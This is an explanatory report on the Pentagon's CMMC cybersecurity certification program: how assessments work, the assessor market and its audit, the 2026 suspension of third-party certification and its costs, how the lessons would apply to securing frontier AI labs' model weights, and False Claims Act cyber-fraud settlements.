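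Each year, a named senior official responsible for the company's compliance must affirm in the Pentagon's supplier database that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. If nobody affirms on time, the company's CMMC status lapses, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. A false affirmation can expose the company to a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

### One Level 2 certification

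Suppose the machine shop has fixed its worst security gaps and now wants a certificate. It scores itself at 104 out of 110, with four requirements still unmet.

The shop first decides which of its systems are in scope and records them in an inventory, a network diagram and the system security plan. If an outside IT company monitors the shop's logs or holds its administrator passwords, the assessors must examine that company's service as part of the shop's assessment, because an intruder could use the logs or passwords to get in. The IT company can also get its own certificate, so it doesn't have to explain the same safeguards to every client's assessors.

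Next the shop hires a C3PAO from a public list. The C3PAO must send at least two certified assessors, one of them qualified to lead. They go through SP 800-171A's assessment objectives and mark each one as met, not met or not applicable. To check least privilege, for example, they might read the list of administrator accounts, ask an engineer how he installs software, and watch what happens when he tries to change a system setting. For each objective the shop fails, they must write down why the evidence is insufficient.

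The shop keeps the evidence for six years. It also computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives the file names and hashes to the C3PAO, which uploads them to a Pentagon system. Investigators could later use the hashes to check whether the shop had rewritten an old policy. This way, the Pentagon doesn't have to collect the shop's security documents, which would be a useful target for hackers.

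A company can correct some failures during the assessment. If the shop fails a requirement because it couldn't find its visitor logs, it has until ten business days after the active assessment to produce them, provided the C3PAO hasn't delivered its final report and the new evidence doesn't undermine a requirement the shop has already met. A certified assessor who wasn't on the team then reviews the team's work. The shop can appeal the result to the C3PAO, and either side can then take the dispute to the accreditation body, which makes the final decision.

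The assessors agree with the shop's score of 104. That is above the 88-point minimum, and the regulation allows all four gaps in a plan of action, so the shop receives conditional status. It can win contracts that require certification as soon as its senior official affirms compliance. The shop has 180 days from the status date to close the gaps, so if that date is 1 March, the deadline is 28 August.

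A C3PAO must return to check only the four unmet requirements. It has to post the result by 28 August, so the shop can't wait until the last week to book the visit. If the shop passes, it gets final status, which lasts three years from 1 March, not from the day it closed the gaps. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires. The Pentagon can then use its ordinary remedies for breach of contract, and the shop can't win more contracts that require the status until it earns a new one.

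Once the shop has final status, no outsider has to examine its systems again until the certificate is due for renewal. An administrator could turn off the audit logs a month after the assessors left, and the yearly affirmation would be the only routine check. If a C3PAO, the accreditation body or anyone else who knows the shop's security raises doubts, the Pentagon's CMMC program office can investigate and send DIBCAC to reassess the shop. DIBCAC's findings override the certificate. Current and former employees are important to this process because they are the most likely to notice that a safeguard has disappeared.

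### Level 3

To qualify for Level 3, a company must first have a final Level 2 certification, with no gaps left open. When DIBCAC assesses the 24 extra requirements, it can also recheck any of the original 110, and it can pause or end the assessment if it finds one unmet. The Level 3 system can be smaller than the Level 2 system, for example a more tightly guarded enclave within it.

Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and a company needs 80 percent for conditional status, which means meeting at least 20. Seven requirements can't go in a plan of action, including the security operations center, the incident response team and the two on supplier risk.

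The choice of these seven is a little odd. One requires the company to record in its system security plan why it chose its security solutions, which, according to the standard itself, has no direct effect on an attacker. But a company could put off for up to six months both threat hunting, which looks for intruders already in the system, and penetration testing, which checks whether they could get in.

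### The market for assessors

The Pentagon could not assess tens of thousands of companies itself, so the 2020 and 2021 designs both relied on private assessors, whom the companies pay. By October 2024 the Pentagon's own assessment center, DIBCAC, had assessed 357 organizations, according to the introduction to the final rule.

A single accreditation body, a nonprofit now called the Cyber AB, authorizes C3PAOs. Its contract with the Pentagon, signed in November 2020, pays it nothing, so it charges the firms it oversees. The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization* lists a $6,000 application fee, and firms also pay an activation fee. A body that depends on such fees has some reason to authorize more firms and to avoid expelling them. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the Cyber AB to disclose its plans for raising revenue to the Pentagon.

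A firm that wants to become a C3PAO must pass checks on its finances and on foreign ownership or influence. DIBCAC also assesses the firm's own systems against the 110 requirements every three years, because a C3PAO's files describe the weaknesses of many defense contractors. Assessors may handle assessment material only on the C3PAO's equipment, although they can examine evidence on the client's computers. The Cyber AB must undergo the same DIBCAC assessment.

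Individual assessors need training, an exam, at least three years of cybersecurity experience and one year of auditing experience. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing. All assessors must also pass a government background investigation or an equivalent, which doesn't give them a security clearance. A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to train and certify assessors, but Miller (2026) reports in *C3PAO certification guide*, written for a training company, that ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has taken over the role. None of these qualifications covers large AI computing clusters, so assessors sent to a frontier lab might never have seen one.

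The main conflict-of-interest rule bars anyone who helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment from taking part in certifying it for three years. Without this rule, a consultant could write a company's security plan and then judge whether the plan was good enough. Members of the system must also disclose conflicts, and people who leave the Cyber AB's staff or board must stay out of CMMC work for a year. Instructors may not work as CMMC consultants while they teach.

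Under the rules, a company still chooses and pays its own assessor, which is the most basic conflict of interest. A strict C3PAO might lose business to one with a reputation for being easy. Financial auditing has the same problem. The regulation's safeguards include the internal review by a second assessor, six years of records and DIBCAC's power to override a certificate. How well they work depends on how often the Pentagon rechecks certified companies, and the regulation sets no minimum number of rechecks.

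### The inspector general's audit of the authorization process

The Pentagon's inspector general examined how firms became C3PAOs in the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). The auditors reviewed the applications of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. There were 12 requirements for authorization, and the auditors concluded that the Pentagon and the Cyber AB had not enforced all of them:

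- The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive thought it might have lost the documents when it moved to a new computer system in 2022. Without them, the Cyber AB could not enforce the code by ending a firm's authorization.
- At four firms, the Cyber AB had not checked that the person responsible for quality control was certified. Pentagon officials had told the Cyber AB about this requirement but had never put it in writing.
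- At all 11 firms, it had not adequately checked that both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead worked there. Where firms said these people were on staff, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted any address that matched the firm's usual format.

The email check was the weakest of these, since an address may still work after its owner has left and doesn't show what job the person does.

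The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three prospective C3PAOs. They agreed with almost all of its findings but thought that two of the three should have failed, both over a rule on disabling inactive accounts. At this stage, one unmet requirement was enough to fail a firm. One of the two was a two-person company that hadn't set a period after which it would disable unused accounts, but DIBCAC's assessors had passed it because it met the intent of the rule. DIBCAC's parent agency later conceded that case but defended the other, arguing that the company's cloud system didn't allow the group accounts the auditors were worried about. Even experienced government assessors can therefore disagree about whether a firm meets a requirement.

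The audit is limited evidence about certification because the 11 firms were not a statistical sample, and the auditors studied how firms gained authorization, not whether they later assessed contractors well. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that an assessor was unqualified. But the Cyber AB was already accepting important facts without checking them when it had authorized only 48 firms, and checking would probably have become harder as the market grew.

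The inspector general blamed the lack of any Pentagon process for checking the Cyber AB's decisions. The Pentagon preferred to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which the Cyber AB would not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest. The auditors objected that this standard wouldn't cover DIBCAC or the CMMC program office, which also take part in authorization. When they published the report in January 2025, five of their ten recommendations were unresolved, including a quality assurance process. The Pentagon had agreed to act on four others, including a full review whenever a C3PAO renewed its authorization. The remaining one was closed because the final CMMC rule already required the person who reviews assessments to be a certified assessor.

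### The planned phases

The Pentagon planned to add CMMC to its contracts over three years, starting with the cheapest assessments. Many defense contracts include options, which let the government extend the work on agreed terms. In the later phases, the Pentagon would use these options to apply CMMC to companies that had already won their contracts.

| Phase | Planned start | What the Pentagon intended to require |
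| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Level 2 certification for new contracts that call for it |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Level 2 certification before extending contracts awarded since phase 1 began, and Level 3 for the most critical programs |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | Every CMMC requirement in all applicable contracts, including extensions of older ones |

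Program offices had some discretion over these dates. They could ask for Level 2 certification during phase 1 and Level 3 during phase 2, and they could postpone phase 2 certification until they extended a contract. According to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), the suspension stopped the rollout in phase 1, with no announced date for resuming it.

The Pentagon expected about 35 percent of the defense industry to need Level 2 certification and only 2 percent to qualify for Level 2 self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig. With about 200,000 companies in the industry, that would be roughly 70,000 certified companies and 4,000 self-assessed ones. Most of the rest would need only Level 1. The 2021 revision allowed more self-assessment, but it therefore did little for companies with CUI, because almost all the companies it spared from outside assessment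 had only federal contract information.

The Pentagon estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need certification, and that C3PAOs would complete 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. The assessments total about 7,500, so the forecast probably covers only these larger companies. If so, small businesses would need additional assessments, which would make up most of the work.

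Estimates of the total vary widely. Miller cites the ISACA official in charge of certifying assessors for a figure of about 120,000 companies that would need Level 2. A Pentagon official had earlier estimated that about 80,000 companies held CUI. Part of the difference may come from how each estimate counts subcontractors. The Pentagon would have trouble determining the actual number because its contracting offices haven't always known which contracts involve CUI.

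## Why did the Pentagon suspend third-party certification in 2026?

The Pentagon suspended third-party certification mainly because officials thought its cost was driving small companies out of defense work. A shortage of assessors and a wider push to buy weapons faster also contributed. But most of the cost that officials cited comes from meeting the 110 security requirements, which the suspension left in force.

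### From the July memorandum to the November hearing

On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended phase 2 of the CMMC rollout and every later phase. The Department of War wrote in its press release that CMMC had "created prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". Michael Duffey, the under secretary for purchasing, said that companies couldn't build weapons fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork", according to the department. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration (SBA), called the program an "untenable barrier". Companies had complained for months. Some small and mid-sized suppliers had told Reuters that high costs and long waits for assessments were making them reconsider defense work, CNA reported. The Pentagon made a stronger claim, that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out.

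Davies's memorandum also created a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to review the program. The task force included purchasing, intelligence, legal and public affairs staff from the Pentagon, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name the members or say how many there were.

The task force asked companies seven sets of questions. According to Holland & Knight (2026), these covered what drives the cost of CMMC, which security controls protect CUI best in practice, and which controls impose a large burden for little benefit. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages, and more than 3,000 people attended its listening sessions. Davies said more than half of the respondents favored pausing CMMC and reforming it to some degree, according to MeriTalk.

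That result is weaker than it sounds. Companies unhappy with the program had the most reason to write, and a respondent can want some reform without wanting to drop outside assessors. Even the Cyber AB, which depends on assessors' fees, told the task force that it strongly supported reducing unnecessary cost, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. However, DefenseScoop notes that some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance, so a single response could represent many companies.

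On 3 September John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, instructed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from their contracts. The Pentagon had issued an earlier version of the instruction in July, which already called for removing or revising the requirements, so the September version probably changed less than Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) suggests. The article describes it as the step that turned a pause into an enforceable rule, which would be harder to reverse. The July version was to last until the Pentagon rescinded it or wrote it into the regulations. If the September version has the same terms, Tenaglia's office could withdraw it with another memo.

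The 60 days ended on 11 September. The task force's report was to go first to Davies, who would decide whether to publish the recommendations. On 27 October Federal News Network reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. At the House Small Business subcommittee hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie, chief executive of the five-person company SmartCert, said the task force agreed with him about CUI marking. He said it had found that clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies that face these costs.

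The witnesses wanted the Pentagon to narrow the program, not abolish it. Lattie said the answer was "not to lower the bar" but to focus the requirements on the information that matters. Allison Giddens, the Georgia manufacturer, wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government questions about CUI directly and get answers by a set deadline, according to MeriTalk. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. Giddens thought this would help but said machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

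A week earlier, the House had passed a bill telling the SBA to give small companies information on complying with CMMC's requirements "or those of a successor program" (MeriTalk, *House Passes Small Business Cybersecurity, Foreign Threats Bills*). The bill would still need to pass the Senate, and it doesn't specify the successor. By then, the planned 10 November start of phase 2 had passed with the pause still in place.

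Any replacement could take years. Summit 7's podcast *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026) predicts that new rules can't take effect before the 2028 election and complains that the Pentagon has no interim plan between doing nothing and changing everything. Summit 7 sells help complying with the existing rules, so it has a reason to discourage companies from waiting. But the prediction is plausible, because the current version of CMMC took four years to go from announcement to its first phase.

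### What contractors still have to do

A machine shop with a controlled drawing has nearly the same duties as before the July pause. It must still meet the 110 requirements, post a score and report break-ins. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that false claims about these duties can still lead to a fraud case. The Justice Department announced the $13 million ILC Dover settlement on 3 November, almost four months into the pause, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

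The suspension changes who checks compliance. Program offices can now ask for at most a self-assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*. The suspension also ended waivers, since there was no longer a third-party certification requirement to waive. Government assessors can still inspect selected companies.

Some companies had already signed contracts that required certification. Under the July instruction, contracting officers had to remove the requirement before extending such a contract, or in its next routine modification. Until then, the requirement stayed in the contract.

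The suspension applies to the Pentagon's staff, but prime contractors can still demand certificates from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5 percent were still deciding. Among subcontractors, 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their prime about the pause.

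Redspin also found that 78.2 percent of respondents were either continuing toward certification or already had it. The company has an interest in that result, and MeriTalk's account doesn't give the number of respondents. The figure also includes companies that were already certified, whose answers don't show how the pause affected plans to get certified. The share that had delayed or significantly slowed their work, 21.9 percent, is more informative. Redspin ran the survey only a few weeks after the announcement, when many companies may have been waiting for the task force's recommendations.

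### What certification costs

The argument over cost centered on the Pentagon's earlier estimate that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000 and the SBA's estimate that a certification would cost $593,800. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the two agencies were counting different things. The table lists both estimates alongside other figures from the debate.

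| Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| About $31,000 | The assessor's fee, within the Pentagon's estimate |
| About $102,000 | The Pentagon's estimate for a small company: the fee, preparation, documents, staff time and the official's affirmation |
| Just under $200,000 | A quote to Lattie's five-person company for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass |
| $388,600 | The SBA's estimate for a small company that may assess itself |
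| $593,800 | The SBA's estimate for a small company that needs an outside assessor |

The Pentagon's estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements, which contractors with CUI have had to implement since the end of 2017. Evidence such as the average score of 51 out of 110 in the 2026 Merrill survey suggests that many had not. A company that has to buy encryption, new login tools and a separate network for CUI can easily spend more on those than on the assessment. The SBA's total includes such costs.

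Certification adds about $102,000 in costs for a company that already meets the security requirements it agreed to. The SBA's figure is closer to what a company with poor security would have to spend before it could win the contract. Officials who quoted $593,800 as the price of certification were including the cost of duties that the company had accepted years earlier.

The SBA's estimates suggest that the suspension can't save companies most of the cost of compliance. A company that assesses itself still faces $388,600 in costs, about 65 percent of the estimate for a company that needs an outside assessor. Dropping the assessor would therefore save at most about $205,000, though this comparison is rough because companies that need an outside assessor may also have larger networks to secure. That saving is also twice the Pentagon's whole estimate for an assessment, so the two agencies seem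 to disagree about that price too. A company would save much more only if it also put off the security work that its contract requires.

But the cost is a burden for small companies. A five-person company that spends $200,000 is spending $40,000 per employee, and it may have to pay before it has won any defense work, which gives established contractors with compliant networks an advantage over newcomers. During the rulemaking, companies asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of reassessments, and it declined. A contractor whose contract pays its actual costs may be able to charge some of the expense to the government, while one working for a fixed price has to include it in its next bid and recovers it only if it wins.

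CSIS also found that many small companies were paying for a level of security they might not need. Prime contractors had been asking for Level 2 from subcontractors whose work didn't currently involve CUI, in case it did later. Their caution makes sense, because a prime risks breaching its own contract if a subcontractor without Level 2 ends up handling CUI. Clearer marking of CUI would reduce the uncertainty that leads primes to ask for Level 2 in these cases.

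Before the suspension, Congress was considering a $50 million grant program to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for assessments, proposed as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. The money would cover the full cost of an assessment, by the Pentagon's estimate, for about 490 companies, or the assessor's fee alone for about 1,600. Either would be a small share of the tens of thousands of companies that the Pentagon expected to need certification. CSIS suggests ten-year loans that companies could repay gradually through their contract rates, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grants that can go toward CMMC.

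### Were there enough assessors?

By late 2025 the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors. If 80,000 companies hold CUI and each needs an assessment every three years, firms have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year. With about 100 firms, that is roughly 267 per firm, or more than one every working day.

There are also too few assessors. At two per assessment, 633 people make about 316 pairs, and each pair would have to finish about 84 assessments a year, or one every three working days. No pair could check 320 objectives at that pace. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who call for thousands of assessors, not around 100. With 1,000 firms, each would have about 27 assessments a year, which seems manageable.

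This calculation describes the finished program, but phase 2 was only its beginning. About 70,000 companies were expected to need certification. If the small ones had followed the pace that the Pentagon forecast for larger ones, all these companies together would have required about 1,100 assessments in the first year, or 11 per assessment firm, and about 37,000 in the fourth, or 370 per firm. On these assumptions, the assessment firms could have handled the start of phase 2, but their number would have had to grow many times over within about three years.

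Companies nevertheless reported long waits before phase 2 had begun. One reason is that some program offices were asking for Level 2 assessments in 2026, ahead of the Pentagon's schedule, and prime contractors were asking their suppliers for them too.

The GAO had warned about this in its 2026 review. Pentagon officials told its auditors that they had not assessed or documented how they would handle a shortage of private assessors. They could issue waivers if the shortage became serious, but the GAO pointed out that waivers wouldn't fix it and that frequent use could undermine the program. CSIS thinks phase 2 might have required many waivers to keep purchases moving, in which case the suspension spared the Pentagon from exempting companies one contract at a time.

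Companies that sell compliance services say instead that too few contractors were ready for an assessment, and their surveys partly support this. A contractor with a score of 51 needs at least 37 more points for even conditional status, so it has little reason to book an assessor. Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026) concludes that the August surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath consistently show contractors to be more confident of their compliance than their evidence justifies. An assessor is less likely to blame a shortage of assessors, though Redspin's letter to the task force, *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026), says the company sees "assessment bottlenecks" directly in its work.

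The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of assessors can go unnoticed while contractors are unready, because they don't join the queue until a deadline forces many of them to join at once. To tell whether unready contractors or too few assessors mattered more in 2026, the Pentagon would need to know how long prepared companies waited and how many openings the assessors couldn't fill. Nobody appears to have published either number.

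Assessing fewer separate systems would ease both problems. Many small companies hire outside IT firms to run their security. Summit 7 argues that certifying those firms and letting their clients rely on the result would be more efficient than examining the same service again for every client. The shared workspaces that witnesses proposed in November would also reduce the number of systems to assess. But they would concentrate many companies' drawings in one place, making their operators more attractive targets for foreign intelligence services.

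### Does a certificate show that a company is secure?

Besides objecting to the cost, Davies said at a conference on 9 September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check of where a company stands at one moment. She wanted a more dynamic system, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and cited advanced AI threats as a reason cybersecurity remains critical.

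Davies is right that a certificate can be out of date soon after the assessors leave. But her objection applies at least as strongly to the Level 2 self-assessments that the suspension left in place. These also check security at one moment every three years, and the company assesses itself. Her argument is a reason to add continuous monitoring or surprise inspections, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should remove outside assessors before it has a replacement.

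The strongest argument for keeping outside assessors is how poorly contractors complied without them. Contractors mostly reported their own compliance for eight years, and according to CSIS, a 2022 inspector general review of ten research contractors found all ten violating the NIST standards. An independent assessor can be wrong or too lenient, but is less likely to miss that a company has no multi-factor authentication. The first-time failures in the Merrill survey also suggest that outside assessors find gaps that companies had missed or hoped to get past them.

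Davies's second complaint was that CMMC doesn't address "how to build cyber resilience for a manufacturing line." Because SP 800-171 is mainly about secrecy, a company could pass and still have to stop production for a month after a ransomware attack. This is a good criticism of the standard, but the suspension didn't change it. Fixing it would mean adding requirements for manufacturers, which would raise costs for the same companies the suspension was meant to help.

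### Which of these problems AI labs would have

The cost of an assessment would not matter to a frontier lab, since even the SBA's figure is about 0.3 percent of the $200 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 awards to the labs. Changes to how researchers work would matter more. If a security rule stopped them from copying weights or using their usual debugging tools, research would slow, and the lab's executives could make Duffey's argument about speed with more force than a machine shop could.

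The labs would not create a queue either. METR found 11 companies whose safety policies cover the security of model weights. DIBCAC assessed 357 organizations between mid-2019 and October 2024, or almost 70 a year, so it could assess 11 labs every year without private firms. Using DIBCAC would also avoid the conflict of interest in letting a company choose and pay its own assessor. Expertise would be the scarce resource, since neither DIBCAC nor the private assessors have much experience with clusters of thousands of AI chips, and most people with that experience work for the labs and their suppliers.

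Because there are so few AI labs, the government could also answer Davies's objection that an assessment covers only one moment. It can't station staff at 80,000 contractors, but it could keep a small team at each lab or continuously collect some of the lab's security logs. Labs need this monitoring more than the machine shop does, because they copy their weights to new servers all the time and an assessment would soon be out of date.

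The small-company problem would return among a lab's suppliers. A lab that followed RAND's rule for suppliers would need some small software vendors and contractors to be as secure as itself. If it was unsure which of them might one day have access to the weights, it would have the same reason as a prime contractor to demand full compliance from all of them. The lab could afford to pay for their security, which most prime contractors haven't done, but a rule would probably have to require it. The problem would also arise if the rules covered university groups or young companies that train smaller models.

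Unclear scope would be a smaller problem for the weights themselves, because nobody has to read a weight file line by line to decide whether it is sensitive, as an official may have to do with an engineering drawing. Related files, such as partly trained versions, would be harder to classify. If officials left their status unclear, labs would either protect too much or argue that the rules covered very little.

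AI labs could well be unprepared too. If some researchers at leading labs still keep weights on their laptops, several labs would not be ready by the deadline for an outside assessment. No one could justify a delay by pointing to struggling small businesses, but each lab is much more important to the government than any one machine shop, and officials might hesitate to cut off a company whose models they use. Eleven companies can also press for a delay more easily than 80,000 can.

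The Pentagon suspended phase 2 with a memorandum, although the CMMC regulation had gone through years of drafting and public comment. Congress had ordered the development of a cybersecurity framework in 2019, but that did not prevent officials from suspending the outside assessments. If Congress wanted independent assessments of AI labs to survive a change of priorities, it would have to require the assessments themselves, limit waivers, and set the schedule instead of leaving it to the agency in charge.

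## What does the False Claims Act add to enforcement?

The False Claims Act makes a contractor that knowingly misrepresents its security to get federal money liable for three times the government's losses, and it pays insiders who report the fraud. While third-party certification is suspended, the Act is the main threat to contractors that misrepresent their security in self-assessments. But the Justice Department has settled fewer than 20 cybersecurity cases under the Act since it made them a priority in 2021. The Act also would not cover an AI lab's general promises to protect its models.

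### What the government must prove

The government has to show that a company asked for federal money, that the request or a statement behind it was false, that the company knew this, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay.

A claim can be an ordinary invoice, and the Act covers requests for payment "whether under a contract or otherwise". A company can also be liable for causing someone else's false claim. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining firm that supplied parts to the Pentagon's prime contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 over allegations that it had caused false claims by failing to protect drawings of those parts, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. A machine shop could therefore face a case even if it bills only a prime contractor and never the government.

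Falsity is harder to show, because an invoice for brackets usually doesn't mention computer security. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, for counseling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. Its bills used codes for particular services and types of staff but didn't disclose that the staff lacked those qualifications. The Court held that a bill can be false if it makes specific claims about what the company provided, and omitting the company's failure to meet a material requirement makes those claims misleading half-truths. It did not decide whether every bill implies that the company has met all its obligations.

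An invoice for brackets might therefore not be enough by itself. Contractors also post scores with the Pentagon and, under CMMC, affirm their compliance, which makes the case easier. If the company used a false score to win the contract, the government's lawyers don't have to argue about what the invoice implied.

Escobar also made materiality a demanding test. Minor lapses don't count, and a requirement isn't material just because the contract calls it a condition of payment. If the government knows that a company has broken a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. Regularly paying that type of claim despite known violations is also strong evidence. Contractors could use this as a defense, since the Pentagon has known since at least 2019 that many suppliers fall short and has kept paying them. The government could answer that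 it didn't know about a particular company's violations if that company had reported a false score.

Under the Act, a company acts knowingly if it knows the truth, deliberately avoids learning it or recklessly disregards it. In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of reporting inflated "usual and customary" prices to government health programs, even though many customers paid less. A lower court had ruled for the pharmacies because their claims fit an objectively reasonable reading of that phrase, whatever they believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and held that whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it actually knew and believed.

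Because SP 800-171 is loosely worded, it matters that liability under the False Claims Act depends on what a company believed about its compliance. A company that honestly misreads a requirement isn't committing fraud. But if its managers believed they were failing the requirement, the company can't defend itself with a generous reading that its lawyers find afterwards. An email from the IT manager warning that the score is wrong may therefore do the company more legal harm than the security gap itself.

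### Damages and the whistleblower's share

A company that loses in court owes triple damages and civil penalties. If a court found that poor security had cost the government $200,000 on the machine shop's contract, the shop would owe $600,000 plus the penalties. The loss is hard to measure because the brackets may be good. The government also paid for secure handling of the drawing and didn't get it, but companies usually settle before a court decides what the secure handling was worth.

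In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in New Orleans, Willett (2026) explains how whistleblower suits proceed. The whistleblower, or relator, files the suit under seal and gives it only to the government, which has 60 days to investigate unless a court extends the period. The government can then take over the case and lead the litigation. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, although the government may still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the suit.

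A successful whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't, plus reasonable expenses and lawyers' fees, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). The whistleblower's share of the machine shop's $600,000 would be $90,000 to $180,000.

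### The cyber-fraud cases

The Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 and reported the first settlement in 2022, according to Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025*. The department has since stopped using the name, Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement* reports, but it still brings such cases. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements through ILC Dover's, ten of them over clause 7012 and SP 800-171. Johnson Controls settled ten days after ILC Dover.

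The table lists nine settlements with companies and universities that did defense work.

| Defendant | Year | Sum | Main allegation | Did a whistleblower sue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misstated its compliance with Pentagon and NASA rules | Yes, a former employee |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Didn't meet security requirements in 15 contracts or subcontracts | Yes, a former employee |
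| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 when the real one was -142 | Yes |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Didn't meet security requirements in 29 contracts and subcontracts | Yes, a former director of engineering |
| Georgia Tech | 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked anti-malware tools and was late with a security plan | Yes |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | Reported 110 when government assessors found -170 | No |
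| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | Didn't secure a network used for quantum computing work | Yes, a former IT employee |
| ILC Dover | 2026 | $13 million | Lacked security plans, required controls and valid scores | Yes, a former director of cybersecurity |
| Johnson Controls | 2026 | $5 million | Didn't control access to protected information or document its security | Yes, two |

The whistleblowers' shares of the settlements suggest who ran each case. The Aerojet whistleblower received $2.6 million, according to Defense Daily's *Aerojet Rocketdyne To Pay $9 Million To Resolve Cybersecurity Violations In Contracts*. That is 29 percent, within the range for suits that the government leaves to the whistleblower. The shares in the MORSECORP, Raytheon, Honeywell and ILC Dover cases were all 18 or 19 percent, as expected if the government had taken over.

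Companies that buy a contractor's business can inherit these problems. The government alleged that Raytheon's failures took place between 2015 and 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Nightwing, which later came to own one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, still had to join the settlement. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* names an investment firm, Gallant Capital Partners, alongside its contractor Aero Turbine. Gallant and Aero Turbine had reported the violations themselves, and the government gave them credit for cooperating.

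Universities can be liable too. Penn State's case involved contracts with the Pentagon and NASA, according to Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Continues to Impact Government Contractors* (2024). Georgia Tech's involved research for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

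The ILC Dover settlement seems to be the largest for failing to protect government data. It exceeds the $11.2 million that a military health benefits contractor agreed to pay in February 2025, after allegedly skipping required vulnerability scans and ignoring auditors' warnings. Law firms call the ILC Dover settlement the largest of its kind, but that depends on whether cases about the sale of cybersecurity services count. Hill ASC, an IT contractor, agreed to pay at least $14.75 million over allegations that included billing for cybersecurity services it hadn't qualified to sell. The government's cybersecurity total for fiscal year 2025 probably includes that settlement. Mondaq reports that the government recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements that year. Seven that appear to belong to that year add up to about $38 million, so the other two must total more than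 $14 million, most of it probably from Hill ASC.

### MORSECORP's two scores

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. The company left the old score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

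The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* confirms both scores, and MORSECORP admitted the facts as part of the settlement. It also admitted that it had used an outside company for email without ensuring that the service met the required standard, and that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems before January 2021, the month it posted its score of 104.

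The admissions are most damaging for the period after July 2022, because by then the consultant had told the company its real score. A contractor that makes an honest mistake can therefore still face a fraud case if it learns the truth and keeps sending invoices without correcting the record.

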